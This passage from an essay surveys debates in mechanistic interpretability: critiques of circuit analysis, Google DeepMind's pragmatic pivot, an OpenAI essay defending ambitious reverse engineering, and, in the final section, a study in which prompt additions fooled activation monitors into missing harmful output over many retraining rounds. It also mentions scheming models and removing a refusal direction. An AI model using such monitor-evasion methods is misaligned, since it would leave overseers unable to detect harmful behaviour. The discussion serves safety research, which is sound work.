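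This is a strong argument against a short explanation of a whole model, but a weaker one against an explanation of one behaviour, because a large model can contain small mechanisms, such as the six neurons that help Llama choose a word after "an". The point about rare cases applies to both kinds of explanation. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a study in which researchers spent months identifying the components behind one task in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

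Some of their other examples are less relevant, such as saliency maps, which fall outside mechanistic interpretability in Olah's original sense. They prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. This method looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthens or suppresses them. It relies on directions and interventions, so they object mainly to circuits and to the hope of understanding a network from its smallest parts upwards.

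### Pragmatic and ambitious programmes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion about priorities but did not give up on the field. The team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, measuring progress by how well they balanced accuracy and sparsity. It stopped prioritizing them in March 2025, and late that year it announced a wider move away from complete reverse engineering. Google DeepMind now says it learned far more from tasks with a clear outcome, because nobody knew how much reconstruction error was acceptable.

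In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), the team proposes choosing a task on which success would be real evidence of progress towards safe AI. Researchers should start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and try more complicated ones only if those fail. The team uses the Sonnet 4.5 case as a template for this approach. The tasks can still test understanding, such as the task of removing a refusal direction.

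The team doubts that full reverse engineering is within reach, partly because of superposition and self-repair. So even researchers who have abandoned the original goal still use these concepts to explain why it is hard.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use, and gives the example of Newton having to predict the applications of mechanics before inventing it. The team allows research driven by curiosity, but aims to explore for about two weeks before looking for a task to validate the work. Two weeks seems sensible for studying a strange behaviour but very short for developing a theory.

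*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the original goal. It argues that behaviour alone may not distinguish an honest model from a scheming one, and that a method is more likely to keep working on a different model if people know why it works. It also disputes that ambitious work lacks measurable goals, since every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of a circuit and so has plenty of room to improve.

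The essay's main evidence is OpenAI's work on sparse transformers. The indirect-object circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all. According to the essay, the sparse models need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of similar complexity, even when everything else is replaced by its average over the whole training text. The reduction is impressive, but the author concedes that purpose-built models are harder to compare with existing ones, and guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models.

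One reply to the essay questions whether the goal is coherent, because no one can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. It also questions whether the goal is ambitious if the aim is only to give more reliable answers than simple methods do. A fair comparison would give both programmes the same audits, including some in which probes and prompts can find no trace of the hidden goal.

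Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* also expresses confidence that researchers can make frontier models understandable, though Goodfire has a commercial interest in that being true.

### Doubts about causal explanation itself

Other critics question whether finding a mechanism lets people predict or control a model at all. They point to Bailey and others (2024), who attacked probes, autoencoders and other monitors that read a model's activations. The attacks added material to the prompt that made the model produce harmful output while its activations looked harmless. The monitors caught almost none of the attacks, and the model still complied more than 90% of the time. Each time the defenders retrained a monitor on every attack so far, the attackers found a new attack, and this continued for more than 70 rounds.

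The critics combine this with the evidence of self-repair. Both suggest that a network can produce the same behaviour through many different internal states, so an explanation of one state may not apply to another.

The attackers deliberately searched for activations that would fool the monitors, and an ordinary model may never produce them. But a developer who trains a model to satisfy a monitor might accidentally push it towards such activations. The problem affects the pragmatic programme at least as much as the ambitious one, since a simple probe is the kind of monitor that failed. Supporters of ambitious work hope that a fuller understanding would be harder to evade, but nobody has shown this yet. The experiment also doesn't rule out mechanisms, because each successful attack still worked through a particular computation, which researchers could compare with the usual one.
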